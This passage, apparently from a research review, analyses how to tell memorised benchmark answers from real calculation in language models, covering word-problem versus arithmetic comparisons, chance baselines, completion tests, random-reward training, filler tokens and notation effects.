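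This is good evidence that the models can use the two skills in turn even when they answer directly, but it covers only easy problems, which are shorter than many in GSM8K. Cheng and colleagues generated 3,600 stories from 1,200 templates, using one or two operations and whole numbers no larger than 50. Llama-3 8B answered only 16.5% of the two-operation problems correctly, so they report two-operation results only for the Qwen models.

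Cheng and colleagues patched only new problems that they had generated, whose answers a model could hardly have memorised. The experiment therefore shows how the models solve problems they cannot recall, and they may treat familiar benchmark questions differently. Patching benchmark problems could help to test this. If a model calculates the answer, changing the operation in its hidden state should change its answer to the result of the new operation. If it recalls the answer, the change should either have no effect or produce something unrelated to the new operation.

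### Other comparisons of words and mathematics

A second study of GSM8K, *Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems* (Calais, Franco and colleagues, 2025), used SymPy to turn word problems into purely mathematical versions. The problems came from GSM8K and ENEM, Brazil's largest college entrance exam. As expected, small models did much worse on the full word problems, where their accuracy was between one-seventh and one-half of their accuracy on the mathematics alone.

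Calais and colleagues concluded that small models struggle more with the text than with the equations. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but the two sets of measurements may be closer than the conclusions. If formulation and calculation are independent, dividing full-problem accuracy by arithmetic accuracy gives formulation accuracy, so a drop from arithmetic to full problems by a factor of two to seven implies formulation accuracy between 14% and 50%. Llama-3 8B's formulation accuracy of 45.7% in letters is within that range. Cheng and colleagues identified arithmetic as the main obstacle because the model's arithmetic accuracy in direct answering was even lower, at 35.2% or less. A model that can solve most of the equations will look weak at reading by comparison, even if it formulates problems as well as Llama-3 8B does.

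If a model always gives the right number when it has memorised the answer, its full-problem score also limits the share of answers it can have memorised. A small model that solves 10% of the word problems can have memorised at most 10% of the answers, whatever its score on the equations.

Models also fell short, as expected, on the chained pairs of GSM8K problems discussed earlier. The shortfall was larger for smaller models and for models specialised in mathematics.

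*From Abstract to Contextual*, a 2026 benchmark, made the comparison in reverse by embedding abstract problems from AIME and MATH-500 in realistic scenarios. In one setting, the story does not make the reasoning more complex, while in the other, the solver must work out conditions that the original problem stated outright. Of the 61 models tested, open-source models lost an average of 13 points in the first setting and 34 in the second, and proprietary models lost 13 and 20. Most errors came from formulating the problem incorrectly, and formulation accuracy fell as the original problems became harder.

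The published question in this comparison is the abstract one, whereas in GSM8K it is the story. Memorised answers would therefore raise the score on the abstract version and make the drop larger, so the 13-point drop may combine the difficulty of the new wording with the loss of recalled answers. *From Abstract to Contextual* attributes most errors to formulation, but a model that had relied on recall would probably also make formulation errors on unfamiliar questions.

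### Problems solved despite a failed part

These studies compare scores over a whole benchmark. Qiao and colleagues, who applied the label "rote memorization" in We-Math, instead sorted each multi-step problem into one of four categories, according to whether the model solved the whole problem and whether it solved the parts.

| | Whole problem right | Whole problem wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All parts right | Complete mastery | Inadequate generalization |
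| At least one part wrong | Rote memorization | Insufficient knowledge |

Qiao and colleagues regard three of the categories as reasonable, since a model that lacks a piece of knowledge may fail the whole problem, and one that has all the pieces may still fail to combine them. They consider the fourth category contrary to human reasoning.

The design of the parts makes the argument stronger than it would be for arbitrary sub-questions. Three expert annotators labelled every problem with the mathematical concepts it required, and at least two had to agree. Experts then split each multi-step problem into one part per concept. Each part after the first gives the correct answers to the earlier parts, so an early mistake does not carry over. The last part has the same question and answer as the whole problem, but it should be easier because the solver receives the intermediate results. A model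 that solves the whole problem should therefore be able to solve the last part too.

The test set contains 360 two-step and 165 three-step problems, along with the 1,215 one-step questions that make them up. As expected, OpenAI's GPT-4o did better on the one-step questions, answering 72.84% correctly compared with 43.64% of the three-step problems. Most of the other models also did much worse on multi-step problems. A model can therefore produce "rote memorization" cases on single problems even when its overall accuracy is higher on one-step questions than on multi-step problems.

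Qiao and colleagues divide the number of "rote memorization" cases by the number of multi-step problems the model solved, not by all of them. A weak model that solves few problems can therefore have a high rate from a small number of cases. An example is the rate of nearly 36%, on the looser count, for G-LLaVA-13B, an open model trained for geometry.

In an earlier study of questions about images, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern but explained it differently. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* paired questions that need reasoning with questions that need only perception. In one pair, the reasoning question was whether a banana was ripe enough to eat, and the perception question was whether the bananas were mostly green or yellow. A model that answered "yes" to the first and "green" to the second had probably reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

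Crowd workers wrote about three perception questions for each reasoning question, 238,000 in all. The models had similar accuracy on the two kinds. But when they answered the reasoning question correctly, they got the perception question wrong 28.14% of the time. Selvaraju and colleagues warned that the models might be learning common answers and biases in the dataset, such as answering "yes" to most yes-or-no questions. A model can learn that kind of habit from training data that doesn't include the test question.

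Selvaraju and colleagues also measured how well people could answer the reasoning questions without seeing the image. Workers answered 52% correctly without the perception questions, and 89.3% when given the perception questions and their answers. The perception questions and answers therefore contained nearly everything a solver needed. Selvaraju and colleagues considered it too hard to check whether a solver needed all of them, because workers would have had to think of every possible way to answer. But the inference that a model used a shortcut depends on whether all of them were needed. Someone might judge a banana ripe from its brown spots without settling whether it was mostly green or yellow.

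### How many cases chance would produce

Random slips can also produce the label "rote memorization", and they do so more often when a problem has more parts. Suppose a model has all the skills for a three-part problem and answers each part correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. It will get all three parts right 72.9% of the time (0.9³) and at least one part wrong the other 27.1%. If its success on the whole problem is independent of these slips, 27.1% of the problems it solves correctly will get the label.

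If r is the accuracy on each part and a problem has k parts, the strict rule labels a fraction 1 − rᵏ of the solved problems. The looser rule for two-step problems labels a fraction (1 − r)². The table gives the rates that chance alone would produce.

| Accuracy on each part | Two parts, at least one wrong | Two parts, both wrong | Three parts, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 0.01% | 3% |
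| 95% | 10% | 0.3% | 14% |
| 90% | 19% | 1% | 27% |
| 80% | 36% | 4% | 49% |
| 60% | 64% | 16% | 78% |
| 40% | 84% | 36% | 94% |

The looser rule removes most of the false labels for an accurate model. GPT-4o's accuracy of 72.84% on one-step questions would give a rate of 47% on two-step problems under the strict rule and 7% under the looser one. The looser rule helps much less for a weak model. A model that got each part right 40% of the time, independently of the other parts, would get the label on 36% of the two-step problems it solved. G-LLaVA-13B's rate is about the same, so guessing could account for a rate of that size.

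Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that misreads a diagram may fail both the parts and the whole problem, which lowers the rate of failed parts among the problems it solves. The table therefore likely overstates the effect of chance for many models. It still gives a baseline, and an observed rate well above it would be hard to explain by slips.

For the question pairs of Selvaraju and colleagues, the baseline is the error rate on perception questions. If a model answers 72% of all perception questions correctly, it will fail 28% of those attached to correctly answered reasoning questions even if the two answers are unrelated. Such failures could mean that the model takes a shortcut, ignoring what it perceives when it reasons, or that it generally perceives well enough but makes random mistakes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that training models to attend to the same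 image regions for both questions raised consistency by about 5%. This suggests that some of the inconsistency was systematic, though the training may also have improved the perception answers.

The strict rule is nearly useless for longer solutions. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the reference solutions of university science and mathematics problems into single steps. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash one step at a time, along with the original question and the correct answers to the earlier steps. On text problems that the model had failed as a whole, it typically got 80% to 90% of the steps right. The full problems were harder than their individual steps, as the argument from an inversion assumes.

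Gao and colleagues analysed only problems the model had failed, so their experiment could not find a solved problem with a failed step. But it shows how the strict rule would classify problems as long as these. The reference solutions to the failed text problems had about 11 steps on average. At 85% accuracy per step and with independent errors, a model would get all 11 right only 17% of the time. If it were no more accurate on the steps of problems it solved, the rule would label 83% of those problems as rote memorization.

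Repeating each question is a better way to separate slips from missing skills, and Gao and colleagues ran every step eight times. Suppose an evaluator counts a part as failed only if the model gets it wrong in at least five of eight runs. With three parts at 90% accuracy, about 0.13% of solved problems would then be labeled by chance, instead of 27.1%. With 11 steps at 85%, the rate falls from 83% to about 3%. The runs have to use random sampling, because greedy decoding would in principle repeat the same answer eight times. A part that still fails in most runs points to a stable weakness on that question. The cause may be a missing skill or the way the evaluator worded the part.

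## Released models on public benchmarks and on newly generated arithmetic

The experiments in the previous section took their arithmetic from the benchmark problems. Other researchers have compared released models' scores on public benchmarks with the same models' scores on arithmetic generated by a program. A model cannot have memorised the answers to new random expressions, so its score on them measures how well it calculates. But the comparison is less direct, because the generated expressions have different numbers from the benchmark problems and often more operations. A model may do badly on them and still be able to do all the arithmetic in the benchmark.

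### Claude Opus 4.5 without written reasoning

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested direct answering on 3,000 generated expressions. Each combines six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99, as in (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means divide and round down. Every prompt showed ten solved examples and asked for only the number. Claude Opus 4.5 got about 46% of the expressions right, compared with 80% to 90% on MATH, the AIME and the AMC, the AIME's qualifying competition.

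The earlier formula requires the benchmark's own arithmetic, so it doesn't apply to the generated expressions. If it did, a full-problem score of 85% and an arithmetic score of 46% would imply a memorised share of at least 72%. The generated expressions take five to seven operations, while many competition problems need very little arithmetic. One that Opus 4.5 solved asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105, which takes two multiplications.

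The octopus problem comes from a second set, 907 mostly easy competition problems that Greenblatt assembled as a cleaner alternative to the public benchmarks. About 600 are from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, about 250 from Hungarian high-school contests, and about 40 from a contest held after the model's training data ended. Greenblatt's best guess is that most of the 907 problems are in the training data, but usually not in the same document as their answers. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of this set, almost the same as its score on the generated arithmetic.

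Other models' scores show that this near-equality is a coincidence of how hard the two sets are. The table gives direct-answering scores from a run in which Opus 4.5 got 46.8% of the arithmetic right.

| Model | Generated arithmetic | Cleaner competition problems | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 47.1% | −6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 45.2% | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 37.0% | −7.0 |
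| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 27.0% | +2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 28.2% | +11.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 24.5% | +12.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% | 31.6% | +15.4 |

Of the 17 models that took both tests, 12 scored higher on the competition problems. The formula would put Qwen3 235B's memorised share at 18% or more, although Greenblatt chose the competition set because it seemed fairly clean. Some of these models may have memorised part of it, since Greenblatt reports checking only Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 for signs of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that the arithmetic expressions are too long for the weaker models. The experimenter chooses their length and could produce a similar gap for almost any model by adding operations. Even a large gap is therefore poor evidence of contamination when the two sets contain different kinds of problems.

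### Success rates and difficulty

Greenblatt's case for contamination doesn't depend on the generated arithmetic. It rests on the finding, also mentioned earlier, that success on the public benchmarks was unrelated to difficulty. A small extension of the earlier formula shows why this matters. Let w(d) be the share of problems of difficulty d that the model can work out, and suppose that it has memorised the same share m at every level. Its success rate is then

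F(d) = m + (1 − m)w(d),

and the drop from easy to hard problems is

F(easy) − F(hard) = (1 − m)[w(easy) − w(hard)].

Memorising a fraction m of the answers multiplies the drop in a model's score from easy to hard problems by 1 − m. Suppose a model can work out 90% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones. With no memorised answers, its score falls by 80 points. With 20% memorised, it falls from 92% to 28%, and with 80% memorised, only from 98% to 82%. So a score of 80% to 90% that hardly changes with difficulty suggests that the model has memorised most of the answers.

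This argument may be stronger than one from an inversion because it compares a model's results on problems of the same kind. It therefore doesn't need a second task or the assumption that arithmetic is equally hard inside and outside a story. If the wording of competition problems made calculation easier, it would raise scores, but there is no obvious reason it would raise them most on the hardest problems.

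The measure of difficulty is the weak point. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 itself rate each problem from 1 (easy grade school) to 10 (harder than any AIME problem) and estimate how long an AIME qualifier would need. If these ratings were mostly noise, success would look unrelated to difficulty even for an uncontaminated model. But on the cleaner set, the success rates of both Opus models fell smoothly as the ratings rose, so the ratings do carry information about difficulty.

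The test shares two limits with the inversion. It works only when the model fails often enough for a slope to appear, and Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the cleaner set when it could reason first, which leaves few failures to show one. Light contamination is also hard to detect, because a drop of 64 points instead of 80 would look normal to anyone who did not know the clean figure.

Unlike outsiders, Anthropic can search its training data. Its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes several filters, one of which dropped any document that shared more than 40% of its 20-token sequences with a benchmark. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand and still found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models, which supports Greenblatt's inference for AIME.

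The card also includes a suspicious answer to a question that asks for a probability in lowest terms and then for the sum of its numerator and denominator. Opus 4.5 arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but it answered 237, which is correct. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. The example is less conclusive than the documents in the training data, because the model had written the correct count, 27,904, just before it wrongly subtracted 1. It could have reduced 27,904/32,768 to 109/128, which gives 237, without writing that step down.

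When a developer publishes no such search, a flat difficulty curve can show that a model does not work out most of its answers, but not whether those answers came from web pages, post-training or another model's outputs.

### Qwen2.5 and unfinished questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for memorised text more directly, with the kind of completion test described earlier. For example, they took a MATH-500 question about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power and cut it off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question.

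The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model specialised in mathematics. LiveMathBench is a benchmark newer than the model.

| Benchmark | Rest of the question reproduced exactly from the first 60% | Correct answer from the first 60% | Correct answer from the whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
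| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

The two AIME rows make the best comparison, although each has only 30 problems. The model did about equally well on the full questions from both years, so the 2025 problems were not much harder for it, but it reproduced a fifth of the 2024 questions and none from 2025. The drop on LiveMathBench is harder to interpret on its own, since the model solved only 7% of that benchmark even when given the full questions.

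Wu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as a control. It reproduced the missing text of 3.8% of the unfinished MATH-500 questions and answered 2.4% of them correctly. The 3.8% is a useful baseline, but the 2.4% is not, because the model answered only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly in this set-up. The instruction-tuned version is a fairer control, with correct answers to 43.6% of the complete questions and 15.0% of those cut at 60% of their length. Either some answers are fairly easy to guess from an incomplete question, or Llama had seen some of MATH-500 too.

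Exact completion is strong evidence that the question was in the training data, but weaker evidence that the answer was, because a model that reproduces the rest of a question can then solve it normally. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the questions it had reproduced at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would get 39% of the unfinished questions right without having memorised any answers. It got 53.6%. The other 14 points may come from memorised answers, from inexact completions that had the same meaning as the original, or from the reproduced questions being easier than average. Wu and colleagues also found orderly solutions and even Python code in the responses, which suggests that the training data contained worked solutions as well as questions.

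Wu and colleagues wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, to produce arithmetic that the models could not have seen. It uses the four basic operations to combine whole numbers between 0 and 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It produced 20 sets of 1,000 expressions, ranging from 1 to 20 steps. The models reasoned in writing on these expressions, unlike in Greenblatt's tests.

With the official chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, accuracy fell gradually as the expressions grew longer. Without the template, accuracy peaked at three steps and then fell. This is roughly the pattern to expect from a model that calculates its answers. For example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, would solve 77% of five-step expressions, 60% of ten-step ones and 36% of twenty-step ones.

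Comparing RandomCalculation scores directly with MATH-500 scores would mean little, because RandomCalculation's answers are often long decimals. One five-step expression evaluates to 8586.00036544592, and few models would get every digit right even with a sound method.

### Training with random rewards

RandomCalculation was mainly used in a dispute about reinforcement learning. In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, reports a resulting gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from rewards for correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the gain had to come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues thought this was a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, while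 Wu and colleagues suspected it was memorised answers.

Wu and colleagues reproduced the gain on MATH-500 and then repeated the training on RandomCalculation, using 700 expressions for training and 300 for validation. Since exact matches were rare, they gave partial credit for answers close to the correct value. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and small gains on five-step expressions faded at ten steps. They attributed the small gains to the model learning the answer format. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve answers on MATH-500 and had not improved its reasoning.

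Part of the gain from random rewards may come from the model learning to cope with the chat template. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. That difference of 21.6 points is about as large as the gain, so learning to cope with the template could account for most of the improvement, whether the model calculated its answers or recalled them.

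Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, support the memorisation account with evidence from inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. During training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. In two comparison models, Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. Yan and colleagues traced the effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to layers 18 to 20, where scaling particular internal signals raised or lowered its accuracy on contaminated benchmarks. However, they treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions whose result changed because of the answer format.

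Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that contamination does not explain the gains from random rewards. In their experiments, random rewards also helped a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, did not gain in the same way. They think the effect depends on how many of a model's attempts are already correct. When most are, random rewards do less damage, and training can strengthen what the model already tends to do.

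Chen and colleagues report that both the Llama base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama result is not a clear counterexample. Their theory does expose a gap in Wu and colleagues' argument that, if mathematical strength explained the gains, random rewards should also work on uncontaminated problems. A model's strength depends on the problems it is given. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition questions, random rewards produced no clear improvement there either. The long random expressions may also have been too hard for the effect to appear.

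*Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause open and notes that the studies used different prompts, training settings and models. Even so, a Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is no longer good evidence that a training method improves reasoning. Wu and colleagues recommend testing such methods on uncontaminated benchmarks and on several model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly concludes that training can make a model more likely to give a particular answer without making it better at new problems.

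### Correct answers after faulty reasoning

In Anthropic's example, the model answered 237 after working that did not lead to that answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, call such a jump a miracle step. They studied Qwen3-4B-Base after training it with rewards for correct final answers. Annotators examined solutions with right answers but unsound reasoning, and sorted the flaws into six types. Miracle steps made up 21 of the 131 flaws. Other types included assuming a rule always holds after checking a few cases, and making an error that happened not to affect the result.

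Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce the answers without reasoning by making it answer directly and collecting its 64 most probable answers to each problem. The correct answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems across AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of flaw.

Mang and colleagues considered several explanations besides memorisation. They thought the problems were too hard for the model to solve easily without written reasoning, because even with it the model solved less than 20% of competition-level problems. Blind guessing also seems unlikely, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The correct answer turned up about as often on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas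 or functions, which are even harder to guess.

An informed guess is harder to rule out. The candidates cover different ranges for different problems, which Mang and colleagues read as a sign of knowledge specific to each problem, but their examples also suggest that the model may have narrowed down the answer from the question. For an AIME problem with the answer 468, they print 13 of the candidates, and all but one are multiples of 13, including 312, 208, 325 and 468. There are only 77 multiples of 13 between 0 and 999. A model that had never seen the answer, but had worked out from the question that it was probably a multiple of 13, could list 64 of them and include the right one more than four times in five.

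All four benchmarks were public before Qwen3 came out, so the experiment has no baseline of problems the model could not have seen. A later AIME would have provided one. There is separate evidence that the model had seen some of these questions. In Wu and colleagues' completion test, Qwen3-4B-Base reproduced the last 40% of the question text for 21.8% of MATH-500 questions and five of the 30 AIME 2024 questions, but for none from AIME 2025. Memorisation is therefore a plausible part of the explanation. However, Mang and colleagues describe the link between memorisation and miracle steps as correlational, and the higher rate of 83% could also arise if those problems were easier to guess.

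The test is also much more lenient than a benchmark score because it counts the right answer anywhere in the top 64, whereas an inversion in direct answering requires the model to rank the right answer first.

### Direct answering on 43 benchmarks

Greenblatt later joined a larger study of direct answering, known as "Think Fast", which Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The study covered 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, knowledge and other areas. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long people typically take on questions that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's time horizon when answering directly was about three minutes, and the figure has doubled roughly every year.

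In a brief discussion of memorisation, Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some questions test factual recall, but say that enough require reasoning for the overall figure to track reasoning well, though imperfectly. They also keep their datasets private so that future models do not train on them. This protects later measurements, but it doesn't remove any contamination from the public benchmarks that existing models may already have seen.

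Memorised answers would make the time horizon too long. Under the formula for F(d), a model with a fifth of the answers memorised reaches 50% overall at the difficulty where it can work out only 37.5% of the problems, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. The reported horizon would then be the time people need for those harder problems. If half or more of the answers were memorised, the model's success rate would not fall below 50% at any difficulty.

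The study's second measure of difficulty offers a partial check. For each question, Ward and colleagues recorded the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini used in any successful attempt out of eight. They dropped the questions it never solved, and report that other models rarely answered these directly. A model that had memorised many answers to very hard problems should have answered them directly more often. But o3-mini may have memorised some of the same answers, in which case it would have needed little reasoning for those questions and they would count as easy.

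## Other explanations for an inversion

A model with no memorised answers can show an inversion if the story makes the arithmetic easier, or if the evaluator tests the two versions differently. The more often this happens, the weaker an inversion is as evidence of contamination.

### Prompt length

A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, and it can use the results at later tokens. A full problem of several dozen words therefore allows more computation than an expression of a dozen symbols, even if the model has to answer without writing out steps.

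Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* by stating each problem several times in the prompt. Opus 4.5's accuracy on the generated arithmetic rose from 46.2% with one statement to 55.1% with two and 60.4% with ten. On the cleaner competition problems, it rose from 45.2% with one statement to 51.2% with five. The table lists results for several models, with the arithmetic results coming from a smaller run.

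| Model | Arithmetic, stated once | Arithmetic, ten times | Competition, stated once | Competition, five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 47.1% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 28.2% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% | 15.5% | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 19.2% | 19.1% |
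| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 13.0% | 24.5% | 25.6% |

The two sets contain different kinds of problems, but comparing them shows how length could affect an inversion. GPT-5.2 scored 2.0 points higher on the competition problems than on the arithmetic, but 6.3 points lower when only the arithmetic was repeated. Length is unlikely to explain the much larger gaps of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and Haiku 4.5, because repeating the arithmetic did not significantly change their scores.

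Repeating a problem gives the model both more tokens and a second reading. A model processes text from left to right, so the first tokens of a problem cannot draw on what comes later, but every token in a second copy can draw on the whole problem. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tried to separate the two effects in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. In February and March 2025, they tested seven models, instructed not to reason, on benchmarks that included GSM8K and MATH. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly harmed none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so for these models the second reading seems to matter more than the extra tokens.

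Stronger models can also benefit from tokens without content. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 100 after each expression, and Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 58.7%, nearly as much as with repetition. The prompt also told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, and that sentence alone might have raised accuracy. When Greenblatt kept the sentence but left out the filler, accuracy on the competition problems was 45.8%, about the same as the usual 45.2%, so the gain came from the filler tokens.

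Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internal states of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, at the filler tokens. When DeepSeek V3 solved questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon, the first number was readable in its internal state early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. They also copied the internal state at the filler positions from one question into another. On simple additions, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the possible outputs, so the model uses what it stores there. On short chains of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

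However, the position of the extra tokens matters. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler placed before the question, and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found little or none. In the latter study, Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic was 45.8% without filler, 44.2% with filler before the problem and 52.5% with the same filler after it. This is probably because the model cannot use a token to calculate with numbers that come later in the text. The opening words of a story should therefore contribute little. Words in the middle could help if the model calculates an early step while it reads the rest, but neither study tested ordinary story text.

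When prompt length affects accuracy, it favours the full problem and so produces false inversions. Repeating the expression until its prompt is as long as the story controls for this. Padding is riskier, because padding by counting to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the arithmetic from 53.2% to 31.8%. If only the expression is repeated, the model reads it more than once but reads the story only once, which may hide a real inversion. It is therefore best to test each version both with its text given once and with its text repeated. An inversion that remains when only the expression is repeated is hard to attribute to length.

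### Notation

A single expression can require more work than the steps a reader would take through the story. Here is a GSM8K problem, in the wording printed by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. How many do they have together? Working in story order takes four operations:

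4 × 20 = 80

2 × 80 = 160

20 + 80 + 160 = 260

The isolated arithmetic as one expression is

20 + 4 × 20 + 2 × (4 × 20).

This expression has five operations because an expression can't name an intermediate result, so the size of Charleston's flock has to be calculated twice. With n flocks, each a multiple of the one before, the story takes 2(n − 1) operations and the expression takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2, so the difference grows with n. The table shows how this would affect the accuracy of a model that gets each operation right 90% of the time, independently, and always formulates the problem correctly.

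| Flocks | Operations in story order | Operations in the expression | Accuracy in story order | Accuracy on the expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 66% | 59% |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 53% | 39% |
| 5 | 8 | 14 | 43% | 23% |

An inversion of 7 to 20 points would appear even without memorised answers. The actual gap is probably smaller, because a model may notice that 4 × 20 occurs twice or simplify the whole expression to 20 × 13. Mistakes in turning the story into an expression would also lower the score on the full problem, narrowing the gap further.

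Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Memory or Reasoning?* that models first parse a complete arithmetic expression, then gather the information at the last token and produce the result there. The models usually do not work through the steps token by token, although for some expressions the result depends on intermediate values that appear at the last token. A long nested expression may therefore require a lot of computation at one position. It is less clear that a story spreads this computation across positions, because in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on short stories, the operation and the numbers also came together at the last position.

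This advantage also depends on the order of the story. If the sheep problem began with Toulouse and gave Seattle's 20 sheep only at the end, a model could not start calculating until then.

Brackets and fractions can change an expression's difficulty without changing its answer. In the babysitting expression, 12 × (50/60), the division comes first, and 50/60 has no exact decimal form. Rounding it to 0.83 gives 9.96, which a model that must answer with an integer could round to 10 or truncate to 9. Without the brackets, a model can multiply 12 by 50 to get 600, then divide by 60, using only whole numbers.

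Unfamiliar conventions can also cause errors. One of Greenblatt's expressions contains (−35 × 23) // 30. The product is −805, and Python's // rounds down, so the result is −27 and the whole expression equals 2,034. A model that rounds towards zero, as many people would, gets −26 and a final answer of 1,966. The ten solved examples in the prompt may have taught the models the rule, but an evaluator who used such notation without examples would be testing knowledge of Python along with arithmetic. A word problem that asks how many full boxes someone can pack doesn't require that knowledge.

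Tokenisation, the way software splits text into tokens, can also differ between the story and the bare expression. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) explains that models have fixed vocabularies and that large numbers break up in unpredictable ways. Llama-3 8B has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000 (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024), so it represents larger numbers with several tokens. The story and the expression usually contain the same numbers, which limits the effect. But the story may have "$1,200" where the expression has "1200", and the model may then receive different tokens. This could favour either version, and writing the numbers identically in both removes most of the difference.

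The more general control is to test several equivalent forms of the arithmetic. One form lists the steps in story order with letters for the intermediate results:

a = 20, b = 4 × a, c = 2 × b. What is a + b + c?

This removes the repeated work, but the model has to keep track of the letters. This version is not always easier, since the chains of equations on which DeepSeek V3 scored only 31% without filler have much the same form. An evaluator could use part of the benchmark to find the form on which the model does best, then compare that form with the full problems on the rest, so that luck in the first part doesn't inflate the chosen form's score.

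### Unequal reasoning

Written reasoning has a larger effect than any factor above. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy on isolated arithmetic by more than 50 points. The comparison could therefore be seriously biased if a model wrote out steps for some word problems but answered bare expressions immediately. This seems plausible because a word problem resembles homework with a worked solution, while a bare expression resembles calculator input.

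A clean model can show an inversion if it writes out steps for even a small share of the full problems. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that it gets 27% of the full problems and 35% of the arithmetic right when answering directly, and that written reasoning raises its full-problem accuracy to 90%. If it writes out steps for a fraction p of the full problems and answers everything else directly, its full-problem accuracy is 27 + 63p percent. This passes 35% once p exceeds 8/63, or about 13%. At p = 25%, the inversion gap would be nearly 8 points.

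Models sometimes write out reasoning even when told to give only the answer. Baherwani and colleagues found this particularly on harder problems. When they asked Claude models to produce their own counting filler before answering, Opus 4.5 wrote explicit reasoning in about 60% of its outputs and Opus 4.6 in about 90%. Baherwani and colleagues discarded these outputs, but the remaining answers tended to be for easier questions. For Opus 4.5 on arithmetic, 67.4% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 58.3% and 57.0% in two set-ups that almost eliminated written reasoning, so discarding outputs had inflated the score by about ten points.

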